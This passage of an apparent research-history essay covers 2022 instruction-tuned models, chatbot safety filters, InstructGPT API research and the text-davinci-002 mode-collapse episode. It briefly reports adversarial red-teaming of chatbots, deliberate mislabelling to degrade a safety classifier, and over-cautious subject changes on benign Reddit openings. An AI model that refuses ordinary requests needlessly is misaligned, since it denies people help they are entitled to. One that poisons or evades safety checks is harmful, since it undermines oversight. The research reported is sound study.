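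The advantage disappeared on the kinds of requests people make to an assistant. *Self-Instruct* (2022) compared several versions of GPT-3 on 252 instructions modelled on everyday uses. The versions trained on T0's data or on Super-NaturalInstructions did far worse than one trained on instructions GPT-3 had generated. That version came within 5% of an early InstructGPT model in its share of acceptable responses. The people who wrote the instructions also judged the responses, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the ranking is consistent with OpenAI's test of T0's data.

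### What the Flan team changed

Google made Flan-T5 by training its T5 models on a mixture of its earlier Flan data, T0's prompts, Super-NaturalInstructions and extra data for reasoning, dialogue and programming. To find out which training choices mattered, Longpre and colleagues repeated the training on the 3-billion-parameter T5 with one element removed at a time.

Flan-T5's training mixed three kinds of prompt. Suppose a question says that a baker has 12 rolls and sells 5, and asks how many are left. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, and the target is "7". A few-shot prompt puts two, three or five solved sums before the question. A step-by-step prompt also asks for the working, so the target might be "12 minus 5 is 7, so 7 rolls are left". Most earlier teams had trained on a single kind of prompt. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot greatly improved zero-shot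 results, although Longpre and colleagues had expected mixing to involve a trade-off, especially in small models.

The Flan team also used input inversion, which swaps the model's input and output. For example, the model might be given "7" and the working, and have to write the question about the baker. T0's data already contained some reversed tasks. The Flan team extended the idea to dialogue and programming. In dialogue, the model reconstructs the earlier conversation from the current turn, and in programming, it works out which problem a piece of code solves. For these added sources, the team made three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

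The team also adjusted how much of the training came from each source. It left out one source at a time, noted the effect on test scores, and then set the final proportions partly by judgement.

The table shows percentage scores on two tests that the team kept out of training. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which PaLM, a much larger Google model, had done worse than people.

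| Training data for the 3-billion-parameter model | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| No step-by-step prompts | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| No added inversion | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |

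Removing the added inversion lowered zero-shot MMLU scores more than any other change did, but didn't affect zero-shot scores on tasks the model had trained on. Removing the few-shot prompts caused the largest drop in few-shot MMLU scores, but slightly raised zero-shot scores on BIG-Bench Hard. The paper's claim that mixing prompts improves every setting is therefore a little too strong.

Meta's OPT-IML (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is an instruction-tuned version of its open base model OPT. The largest version, OPT-IML-Max, has 175 billion parameters and scored 49.1% on zero-shot MMLU, while the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 50.3%. The smaller model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, so a university group could run it on one graphics card.

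This result does not isolate the effect of Flan's data, because T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens and OPT on only 180 billion. A fairer comparison uses the same 3-billion-parameter T5 throughout. It scored 46.1% after training on T0's collection and 35.6% after Super-NaturalInstructions, both at least 4 points below its score with Flan's recipe.

### Why a high MMLU score does not make an assistant

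MMLU questions offer four answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. A score of 50.3% reflects a fair amount of knowledge, but a model can reach it without writing a sentence.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* shows how much better a model can be at one of the two abilities than at the other. The researchers trained copies of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and tested each copy on MMLU and on 805 open-ended requests. For each request, GPT-4 chose between the copy's response and one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

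| Data used to tune LLaMA 13B | Average response in the data | MMLU | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 31 tokens | 50.6% | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | 65 tokens | 45.0% | 21.9% |
| ShareGPT | 358 tokens | 49.3% | 70.5% |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots such as ChatGPT and then posted online. The Flan data produced the best MMLU score of any single dataset but one of the worst results on open-ended requests. GPT-4, which judged the responses, favoured long answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a response. This bias probably exaggerates Flan's weakness on open-ended requests, but a few words are still an inadequate answer when someone has asked for a letter or an explanation.

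In the same experiment, researchers prompted the untuned LLaMA to produce hateful text about various groups, and 82.6% of its outputs were toxic. Training on Flan reduced this to 61.4%, and training on Alpaca's data reduced it to 58.1%. Training on ShareGPT reduced it to 2.5%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse from the chatbots' replies in those conversations.

Flan-T5's benchmark results were uneven. Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) found in *INSTRUCTEVAL* that the 11-billion-parameter version scored 67.2% on a test of reading and arithmetic, compared with ChatGPT's 64.1%, but 54.5% on MMLU, compared with ChatGPT's 70.0%. It solved none of 164 short programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 48.1%.

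### Why the developers left out human feedback and most conversation

Longpre and colleagues gave two reasons for not using human feedback. First, human feedback datasets were far less public than instruction data and might suit only the model they were collected for. Second, the earlier paper that introduced Flan-T5 had reported that instruction tuning alone improved people's ratings of open-ended responses. That improvement was over untuned models, so it is consistent with poor results against text-davinci-003. Longpre and colleagues also wrote that the closed data behind models such as InstructGPT "inhibits the research community's ability to analyze and improve these methods".

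This is good evidence that preference data was the scarce resource, since it comes from people at Google who had plenty of computing power and a strong open model. But scarcity is not the whole explanation, because they also observed that training on human feedback had lowered scores on traditional benchmarks, which were the scores they were trying to raise.

The same priority affected how developers treated dialogue data, which appeared to add little to MMLU performance. When Longpre and colleagues removed it from an equal mixture of sources, the MMLU score fell only from 47.3% to 47.1%, the smallest drop for any source.

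At Meta, Iyer and colleagues went further and left dialogue data out of the released OPT-IML models because it lowered scores on their validation tasks. When they added data from BlenderBot 3, Meta's own chatbot, to the training of a 30-billion-parameter model at just 0.5% of the mixture, the average zero-shot score fell from 46.0 to 44.8. The model had become worse at giving the single word or fixed phrase that some tasks required. For anyone building an assistant, a slight tendency to give longer answers would have been a minor drawback or even a benefit. At least part of the gap between these models and InstructGPT therefore came from what their developers chose to optimise, and they could have chosen differently with data they already had.

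### Assistants made from Flan-T5

In 2023 several groups trained Flan-T5 further on assistant-style data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) describes FastChat-T5 as the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Chia and colleagues made Flan-Alpaca by tuning Flan-T5 on the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, and included it in their own comparison.

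They used Anthropic's 2021 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which a model chooses between two ready-made responses. They also gave some of the models 200 writing prompts and had ChatGPT score the results from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence. In the table, T5 and the two Flan models have 11 billion parameters, while Alpaca and Vicuna (a LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT) have 13 billion.

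| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Honesty | Relevance of writing | Coherence of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 46.4% | 54.8% | 58.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Flan-T5 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 2.58 | 3.15 |
| Flan-Alpaca | 74.2% | 81.4% | 77.4% | 3.51 | 3.46 |
| Alpaca | 49.7% | 51.2% | 51.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Vicuna | 60.3% | 70.1% | 55.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
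| ChatGPT | 90.7% | 91.2% | 78.1% | 3.78 | 3.93 |

The extra training changed how the model wrote. Asked to assess the view that ethics should not constrain scientific research, Flan-T5 produced two sentences about the state's duty to protect the public, while Flan-Alpaca wrote a paragraph that tried to set out both sides. The extra training also lowered the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 43.9% to 23.3%.

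Flan-T5 scored much higher on harmlessness than Alpaca and Vicuna, although both behave far more like assistants. The most likely explanation is the test's format, since Flan-T5 was trained on a huge scale to choose between given answers. Alpaca's scores are close to chance and lower than those of the LLaMA model it came from, which also suggests that the test partly measures skill at multiple choice. Flan-T5 still did not always pick the safer response. In one question, a parent going out to see a film asks the assistant to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, and Flan-T5 chose the response that agreed. Alpaca's data did not improve Flan-T5's harmlessness score, which fell from 75.9% to 74.2%, a difference of one question out of 58.

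Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023), in *LaMini-LM*, came closer to testing refusals in free text. They found that Flan-T5 models struggled with ordinary users' instructions, and that further tuning on suitable data reduced the problem. They tuned models on 2.58 million instructions with responses from ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then asked each tuned model 40 questions it ought to reject, such as questions about events that never happened or about the far future. Their largest Flan-T5, with 783 million parameters, rejected 8. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on the same data rejected 28, gpt-3.5-turbo rejected 39, and Alpaca rejected none. So a small Flan-T5 could learn to decline some questions, but the same data worked much better on a larger and different base model.

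In Wu and colleagues' toxicity test, the two smallest Flan-T5 models produced toxic text more often after the new training. Out of 1,000 toxic openings, the smallest model continued 25 with toxic text before the training and 46 after it. The next size up went from 30 to 51, while the largest barely changed. Wu and colleagues did not explain the increase. The original models may have written so little that they had few chances to produce toxic text.

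### How much the release date matters

Flan-T5 came out in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT. Outsiders had hardly any time to publish work on the model before the end of the year, and they could not rerun its training with changes until Google published the full collection of data and templates in January 2023. The lack of such papers in 2022 therefore doesn't show whether academics were interested in open models. T0 and Tk-Instruct are better tests of their interest, because they had been available for about 14 and 8 months by the end of 2022.

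Flan-T5 had been available for five months when Taori and colleagues made their claim in March 2023, so its release date is much less of a problem for using it as a counterexample. Whether it came close to text-davinci-003 depends on the test. In Iyer and colleagues' comparison, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was reasonably close on BIG-Bench Hard, scoring 45.3% to text-davinci-003's 50.9%. It was further behind on MMLU, and the Flan data's 3.2% win rate on open-ended requests suggests that it would have been far behind as an assistant.

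The later conversions don't show that researchers could have built a Flan-based assistant as easily in 2022. Flan-Alpaca, FastChat-T5 and the LaMini models were all trained on the outputs of OpenAI's assistants, and there were no ChatGPT conversations to train on before November 30. A group that downloaded Flan-T5 in October would have needed to write demonstrations or find human-written dialogue. Flan-T5 would have been a good starting point, since Longpre and colleagues found that it learned new tasks faster than plain T5 and ended up more accurate. To study refusals, though, the group would have had to supply the refusals itself, as with T0.

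## BlenderBot 3: an open chatbot that could decline requests

Researchers who wanted to study refusals with T0 or Flan-T5 had to supply the refusals themselves. BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022, already declined to continue some conversations. Meta designed it mainly for open-ended conversation, published its weights, and put it on a public website where adults in the United States could talk to it.

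BlenderBot 3 came in versions with 3, 30 and 175 billion parameters. Anyone could download the two smaller ones, but people had to apply for the largest, according to Shuster, Xu and colleagues in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Academic researchers were eligible, so hardware was probably the bigger obstacle. The largest version required 384 gigabytes of memory and the middle one 56, according to the *BlenderBot 3* project page on the site of ParlAI, Meta's dialogue software.

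The two larger versions began as OPT, the base model that Meta later used for OPT-IML. Meta fine-tuned them on about 4 million examples, including factual questions, conversations based on web pages, small talk between people playing characters, and dialogues in which a customer wants something done. Only about 6,000 dealt with safety, and these taught the model to accept criticism after an offensive remark rather than to decline requests.

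### How a message passed through the system

One model carried out nearly every step of a reply, and a code in its input indicated which step to perform. Suppose a user asks whether any good films about chess have come out lately. The model first decides whether to search the internet and whether to consult its notes on the user. If it searches, it writes a query, an ordinary search engine returns documents, and the model copies out a relevant passage. It then uses that passage to write its reply. If it needs neither a search nor its notes, it picks something already mentioned in the conversation and bases its reply on that.

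The safety checks were separate from this process. A classifier trained to label messages as safe or unsafe and a list of keywords checked the user's message, then the chatbot's reply before the user saw it. If either check flagged the message or the reply, the system changed the subject. It gave fixed replies to messages about self-harm or medical matters such as covid.

The refusal came from a filter, and the language model had no part in the decision. Researchers can use such a system to count false alarms, compare different wordings of a refusal, or study how people react when the chatbot avoids a topic. They can't use it to find out which computations inside a language model lead it to refuse, or how many training examples it takes before the model also refuses a disguised request. Studying those questions, as researchers later did with LLaMA-based models, requires a model that has itself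 learned to refuse.

Shuster and colleagues also tested the models without the filter, as anyone who downloaded them could choose to run them. When users made hostile attempts to provoke the largest version, 27.8% of its responses were flagged as unsafe by at least one of three automatic tools, compared with 22.2% for plain OPT. The fine-tuned model did better than OPT on ordinary messages and on less devious unsafe ones, but without the filter it evidently could not refuse reliably.

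### A learned change of subject

Meta's researchers had already trained a kind of refusal into an earlier BlenderBot. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared filters with a method called "baked-in" safety. The researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations of a 2.7-billion-parameter model. If the classifier flagged the latest message or its reply, they replaced the reply with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and a random harmless topic, such as paddleboarding. The trained model then had to detect on its own when to change the subject.

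To test both methods, the team paid crowdworkers to goad various chatbots into saying something offensive. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Open questions about sensitive subjects worked better than swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The researchers used most of it to train a better classifier and kept 180 conversations for the test, in which three people judged each response.

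| Safety method | Safe responses in the adversarial test | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Learned by the model, two versions | 75.6% and 78.3% | 0.0% and 0.5% |
| Filter with an ordinary classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same filter plus one for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

The adversarially trained filter gave safer results than the learned method and rarely interrupted an ordinary conversation. Adding the topic filter, which covered subjects such as politics and religion, made four more of the 180 responses safe but raised the rate of needless interruptions from 0.3% to 4.8%. The test somewhat favored the adversarially trained filter, because the filter's training data came from the same kind of conversation. The workers had also targeted six other versions of the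 chatbot in the 180 test conversations, so nobody had yet looked for this filter's particular weaknesses.

Xu and colleagues also varied how often the altered examples appeared during fine-tuning, to see how the amount of safety training affected the learned behaviour. They then gave the model 2,000 openings from Reddit, where unsafe messages are common, and 2,000 from a set of friendly conversations.

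| Relative weight of altered examples | Changes of subject, Reddit | Responses flagged as toxic, Reddit | Changes of subject, friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

This experiment, from two years before ChatGPT, studied how training produces refusal. The model learned to tell friendly chat from Reddit, since even the highest weight on safety training hardly affected friendly chat. On Reddit it probably became too cautious. At the highest weight, it changed the subject in about two-thirds of cases, although the toxicity classifier had flagged only 10% of the original model's responses to the same openings.

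BlenderBot 2, which Meta released openly in 2021, used baked-in safety, meaning that the model itself had learned when to change the subject. BlenderBot 3 went back to a filter because this was safer and no less engaging in Meta's evaluations. The older chatbot was therefore better for studying the internal causes of refusal. However, its refusals were a template with a random topic inserted, so researchers could not use them to study how a model explains a refusal or helps with the harmless part of a request.

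Xu and colleagues had foreseen that anyone who downloaded an open model could leave out its filter. They also noted that a filter needs extra computing power, though developers can improve it without retraining the chatbot.

### Apologising and objecting

Changing the subject is a poor response to someone who has just complained about an offensive remark. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) collected data for training chatbots to respond better. They took exchanges from the adversarial dataset that ended in an unsafe message. One group of crowdworkers wrote objections to these messages, and another wrote polite replies accepting the criticism. After checks, 7,881 dialogues remained, and BlenderBot 3's 6,000 safety examples came from them.

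The team fine-tuned the first BlenderBot on these dialogues, mixed equally with ordinary conversation. The model then apologized in about 90% of its responses to criticism, up from 19.2%. Judges compared this version with the same model behind a filter, and chose the apologetic version as more likely to lead to a civil conversation 81% of the time and as more engaging 65% of the time.

Ung and colleagues also checked whether the model apologised unnecessarily. In ordinary conversation the word "sorry" appeared in 6.1% of its responses, up from 4.7%, and most of these cases expressed sympathy. The rate rose to 25% when, through a small flaw in the training data, only the ordinary conversations came with character descriptions. The model had apparently learned to apologise when a description was missing, and fewer than half of these uses of "sorry" were appropriate. The finished model could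 also misread whom a criticism was about. After it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920, a user called that sexist, and the model apologised as if its own remark had been sexist. It also promised to reflect on its mistakes, although nothing in the system updated its weights.

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) objected to changes of subject for a different reason. In *ProsocialDialog*, they argued that evasive replies disrupt conversation and may shut down legitimate discussion of race or gender. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, wanted chatbots to disagree with harmful statements and explain why. For their dataset, they had GPT-3 write the lines of a speaker with a harmful plan or opinion, such as refusing to get treatment for a sick child, so that people didn't have to. Crowdworkers chose or wrote a relevant social rule, such as "You should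 look out for others", and used it to compose a constructive objection. The dataset has 58,137 dialogues and about 160,000 different rules.

The researchers trained a chatbot called Prost on this data and on ordinary conversations, starting from the open model behind the first BlenderBot. One version of Prost wrote a rule before each objection. The researchers then tested several models on toxic comments from Reddit and labeled each response with a classifier.

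| Model | Disagreed | Agreed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 61.8% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-3 | 11.2% | 18.6% | 70.2% |
| InstructGPT | 3.3% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Prost, response only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 77.9% |
| Prost, rule and response | 38.7% | 4.6% | 56.7% |

BlenderBot 2 was trained to change the subject, so its neutral responses are unsurprising. InstructGPT was neutral nearly as often, so in this respect the closed assistant was no better for research than the open chatbot. The version of Prost that wrote rules disagreed most, but another classifier rated 19.3% of its responses as offensive, compared with 2.7% for InstructGPT. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier rated some objections as offensive because an objection often has to repeat the offensive idea it rejects.

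They also trained a separate model, Canary, to detect problems and write the relevant rules. When they added Canary's rules to GPT-3's prompt, judges rated its responses about as good as InstructGPT's overall and better at encouraging good behaviour. The test dialogues came from the team's own dataset, which favoured Canary. Even so, six months before ChatGPT's release, a largely academic team had studied how a model should respond to harmful statements. They used open models for training and paid for access to closed ones for comparison.

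### What the public conversations produced

The BlenderBot 3 website asked users to approve or reject individual messages. Anyone who rejected a message could give a reason, such as that it was off topic, incorrect or rude. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said.

Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that within days the chatbot had repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. Meta AI defended the public test in an 8 August update to its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That rate probably understates the share of offensive replies, because Shuster and colleagues' figures for the largest version show that users left feedback on only about 7% of messages, and most of it was approval.

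Users most often complained that the largest version was off topic or ignoring them, flagging 1.15% of its messages for this reason. Meta AI acknowledged that avoiding sensitive subjects could make replies seem off topic, so some of these complaints may have been about the filter. Researchers would need the conversations to find out, but Meta did not release them until June 2023, too late to help anyone in 2022. It also released an improved model called BlenderBot 3x. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) presents the data as a resource for the research community. In a talk of the same name, Jason Weston, one of the developers, counted 6 million interactions. According to ParlAI's page on the update, people judged 94.4% of the new model's responses to be good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

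Public feedback was also unreliable. Crowdworkers who reviewed a sample agreed with 79% of users' rejections and 70% of their approvals. They judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) measured how much hostile users could degrade a safety classifier trained on their labels. The classifier's error rate was 4% with only well-meaning users and 31% when half the users mislabelled messages on purpose. The team's best method, which looked for users who were repeatedly unreliable, reduced the error rate to 12%.

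When BlenderBot 3 came out, one set of feedback was available, from more than 20,000 conversations that Meta had paid crowdworkers to hold with chatbots. The crowdworkers rated responses, identified what had gone wrong and suggested improvements. Training one 3-billion-parameter chatbot on both the ratings and the corrections raised its share of good responses from 49.3% to 59.1%. Reward models normally learn from comparisons between responses, and these ratings apply to single responses, but they gave academics open human judgements to use in related methods.

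### Whether small talk can stand in for assistance

An obvious objection to using BlenderBot as evidence is that it mostly made small talk, where a user loses very little if the chatbot changes the subject. Xu and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would rather talk to at length, and found no significant difference between the unfiltered model and the one with the adversarially trained filter. An assistant's refusals can do much more harm. If someone asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, a refusal fails a worried parent, but an answer may endanger a person considering self-harm. This tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is central to research on refusals, and Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless dataset has human comparisons for both aims.

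BlenderBot 3 could help users with some tasks. In one evaluation, crowdworkers chose from about 1,000 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes, and asked the chatbot for help. They rated 64.8% of the largest version's responses as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT with worked examples in its prompt. Judges also compared BlenderBot 3 with a version of InstructGPT on questions about recent news. They found the two about equally truthful, but BlenderBot 3 was more up to date 82% of the time because it used a search engine. These tests measured the quality of the chatbot's help but not whether it declined the right requests.

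The definition of "unsafe" is a more serious limitation. The crowdworkers who built the adversarial dataset judged whether a message would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. That standard works for identifying insults and prejudice, but polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon might well pass it. A classifier trained on these judgements would be a poor guide to which requests an assistant should refuse.

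The objection therefore holds for research on the trade-off between helping and avoiding harm, which BlenderBot could barely support. It is much weaker for research on false alarms, the tone of refusals and how training teaches a model to decline, because researchers studied all three on open chatbots between 2020 and 2022. The baked-in method also doesn't depend on small talk, so a group with a set of harmful requests could have used it to add refusals to Flan-T5.

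## InstructGPT through OpenAI's interface: an assistant without its weights

In 2022, researchers could pay to use InstructGPT and so study an assistant without building one. OpenAI had offered early versions through its interface for more than a year before making them the default. Some academics had help with the cost. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) thanked OpenAI in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* for access and credits from a programme for academic users.

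### What an account allowed

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. OpenAI's interface showed users the most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities. Researchers could also get the probability of a continuation they had chosen. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model that has offered this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early commercial model.

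They give an example of why reading a model's probabilities is useful. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, and the model must predict what she fills an old sweater with instead. A researcher who can read the probabilities can check whether the model rates "leaves" above "water", even if its first choice is neither.

OpenAI also let customers fine-tune the original GPT-3 base models on their own examples, though the resulting weights stayed on its servers. It did not offer fine-tuning for InstructGPT. A reply on OpenAI's forum said that the company was still working on fine-tuning for text-davinci-002, its latest InstructGPT model.

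Outsiders could not read InstructGPT's activations, so they could not use a method like CCS on it. They also could not access the reward model, run PPO on InstructGPT, or keep a copy of a model in case OpenAI withdrew it.

| Research | What the interface allowed | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Recording which requests InstructGPT declined | Finding the internal cause, or training InstructGPT to refuse more or less |
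| Helpfulness | Collecting full answers to any request and having people judge them | Training InstructGPT further, or repeating a test after OpenAI withdrew the model |
| Preference training | Collecting responses for people to compare, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on the best ones | Running PPO, or comparing a model before and after it |

InstructGPT was a poor subject for research on refusals because OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness when training it. Token probabilities would have helped a little, because a researcher could have used them to measure how likely the model was to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I'm sorry", even if it never did so.

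Researchers could generate responses for preference training through the interface, but they couldn't do the training there, because the fine-tuning service offered only supervised fine-tuning. They could partly approximate preference training by generating many responses, choosing the best and fine-tuning GPT-3 on those.

### Training GPT-3 on written criticism

Scheurer and colleagues, based mainly at New York University, did something close to this in April 2022. They thought comparisons were inefficient feedback, because a judge who prefers one summary to another does not explain what was wrong with the rejected one. They wanted a model to learn from written criticism instead.

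InstructGPT first summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote feedback on each summary. They then gave InstructGPT each post with its summary and feedback, and had it write 20 revisions of the summary. They used another OpenAI model to turn the feedback and each revision into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept the revision most similar to the feedback. Finally, they fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on the 100 chosen revisions, because OpenAI did not allow them to fine-tune InstructGPT itself.

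Evaluators compared summaries of 100 new posts with the ones the posts' own authors had written. A tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9% |
| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions | 51.0 ± 5.0% |

Fine-tuning on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries accounts for 25 of the 32 points that GPT-3 gained, so most of the improvement came from imitating an assistant. The benefit of the feedback is less certain. Evaluators preferred the model trained on revisions to the one trained on unrevised summaries 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time. The margins are standard errors, so that result is only 1.4 standard errors above an even split. The evidence for the revisions themselves is stronger, since evaluators preferred them to InstructGPT's first summaries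 67.0 ± 3.1% of the time.

The study also shows why a researcher might have paid for a closed model. In a preliminary test, the team asked models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence containing as many as ten. The largest GPT-3 model did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the largest InstructGPT model 35.6%. At the next size down, the rates were 8.7% for GPT-3 and 5.4% for InstructGPT. OpenAI had not disclosed that size, so the team used EleutherAI's estimate of 6.7 billion parameters, slightly more than the open GPT-J has. A group limited to GPT-J would probably have concluded that models could not use written feedback.

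### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that relied on the interface's token probabilities. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models do worse, since they usually do better. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, because no entry demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences.

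Ten of the 11 winning tasks asked the model to choose between given answers. For each example, the loss was

−log [p(correct) / Σ p(option)]

where the sum runs over all the permitted answers. One task asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The options are "heavy" and "fonder". Suppose a model gives "heavy" a probability of 0.06 and "fonder" 0.54. The correct answer's share is then 0.1, and the loss is about 2.3. A model that favoured neither would have a loss of about 0.7. On this task, most families of models got steadily worse as they grew, apparently because larger models have learned the proverb more thoroughly.

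The organisers also compared the GPT-3 base models with versions OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Tuning made some problems worse. When told to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, larger models tended to correct the mistake, and this tendency was stronger in OpenAI's tuned models and Anthropic's RLHF models. But tuning helped when models were asked to end a sequence of alternating letters unexpectedly. The larger base models always continued the pattern, while some tuned GPT-3 models broke it.

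These are useful findings about helpfulness, and the entrants needed only the interface to contribute. But the organisers had to test the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that entrants had not merely found quirks of GPT-3. Anthropic also provided results from 15 points during a model's pretraining, a comparison that outsiders could not have bought from OpenAI. These results showed that performance on some tasks got worse as training went on.

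The contest's trends also proved less general than they first looked. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose in still larger ones. The larger models were from Google's PaLM family, which had up to 540 billion parameters and which outsiders could not use at the time. With one worked example in the prompt, performance did not keep falling with size on any of the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues reply that on three of the tasks counted as reversals, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

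### The mistake about text-davinci-002

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The original title ended with "due to RLHF". The post described mode collapse, a drastic bias towards particular answers, in text-davinci-002, which janus and many others believed OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same answer every time, that there is no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The older base model, davinci, gave varied replies. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed the favoured number, but text-davinci-002 usually still had one. Its answers were more random when the prompt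 imitated a Python session.

One possible explanation was that tuning had only lowered the model's effective temperature. Temperature is a setting, T, that replaces each token's probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, while lowering it exaggerates the differences. If tuning had worked like a lower temperature, raising the setting should have brought the variety back. But the answers about bugs barely changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they quickly turned into nonsense. This fits the arithmetic, since a token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is still about 27 times as likely at 1.4 and 11 times at 1.9. At 1.9, thousands of irrelevant tokens have also gained probability.

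Janus also changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. The model usually adapted to the change for a sentence or so and then returned to its standard conclusion, sometimes word for word. Reinforcement learning seemed a natural explanation, because it trains a model to find responses that score well, whereas pretraining trains it to match the variety of real text.

Several people then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus added a correction to the post and published it separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, admitting that for months janus had described the model's behaviour as "due to RLHF" to dozens of people, none of whom had objected. The only public clue janus found was a footnote to OpenAI's January announcement, in which the company disclosed that the InstructGPT models on the interface came from a "similar but slightly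 different training method" that used the same human feedback data.

According to OpenAI's model index for researchers, a page listing its models and their training, the company made text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. FeedME uses human judgements to select examples, but it doesn't optimise the model against a reward model. The index identified text-davinci-003 as the model trained with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* dates its release to 28 November, which was two days before ChatGPT's. So for most of 2022, researchers who paid for OpenAI's best instruction-following model in order to study RLHF were studying a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

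People still disagree about who was at fault. The forum post *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, from February 2025, called this a definitive case of lying about research. One reply said that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but had done little to correct a mistake that anyone could easily make without reading the documentation very carefully. The original poster then asked for one example of someone who had understood correctly before the index appeared. The charge of lying seems too strong, given the footnote. But careful reading would not have been enough to avoid the mistake, because Ouyang and colleagues had used the name InstructGPT for models trained with RLHF, OpenAI used the same name for the models it sold, and "slightly different" does not suggest that the reinforcement learning was missing.

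### What the episode did to the evidence on RLHF

Janus's observations of text-davinci-002 did not depend on how OpenAI had trained it, but explaining them did. Learning that the training method was FeedME rather than RLHF did not settle the explanation. When asked where the top-rated outputs in FeedME's training data had come from, Jan Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. OpenAI did not specify how it had trained those earlier models, but if some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitation.

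A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tried the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 did not appear. To compare models, the follow-up measured entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

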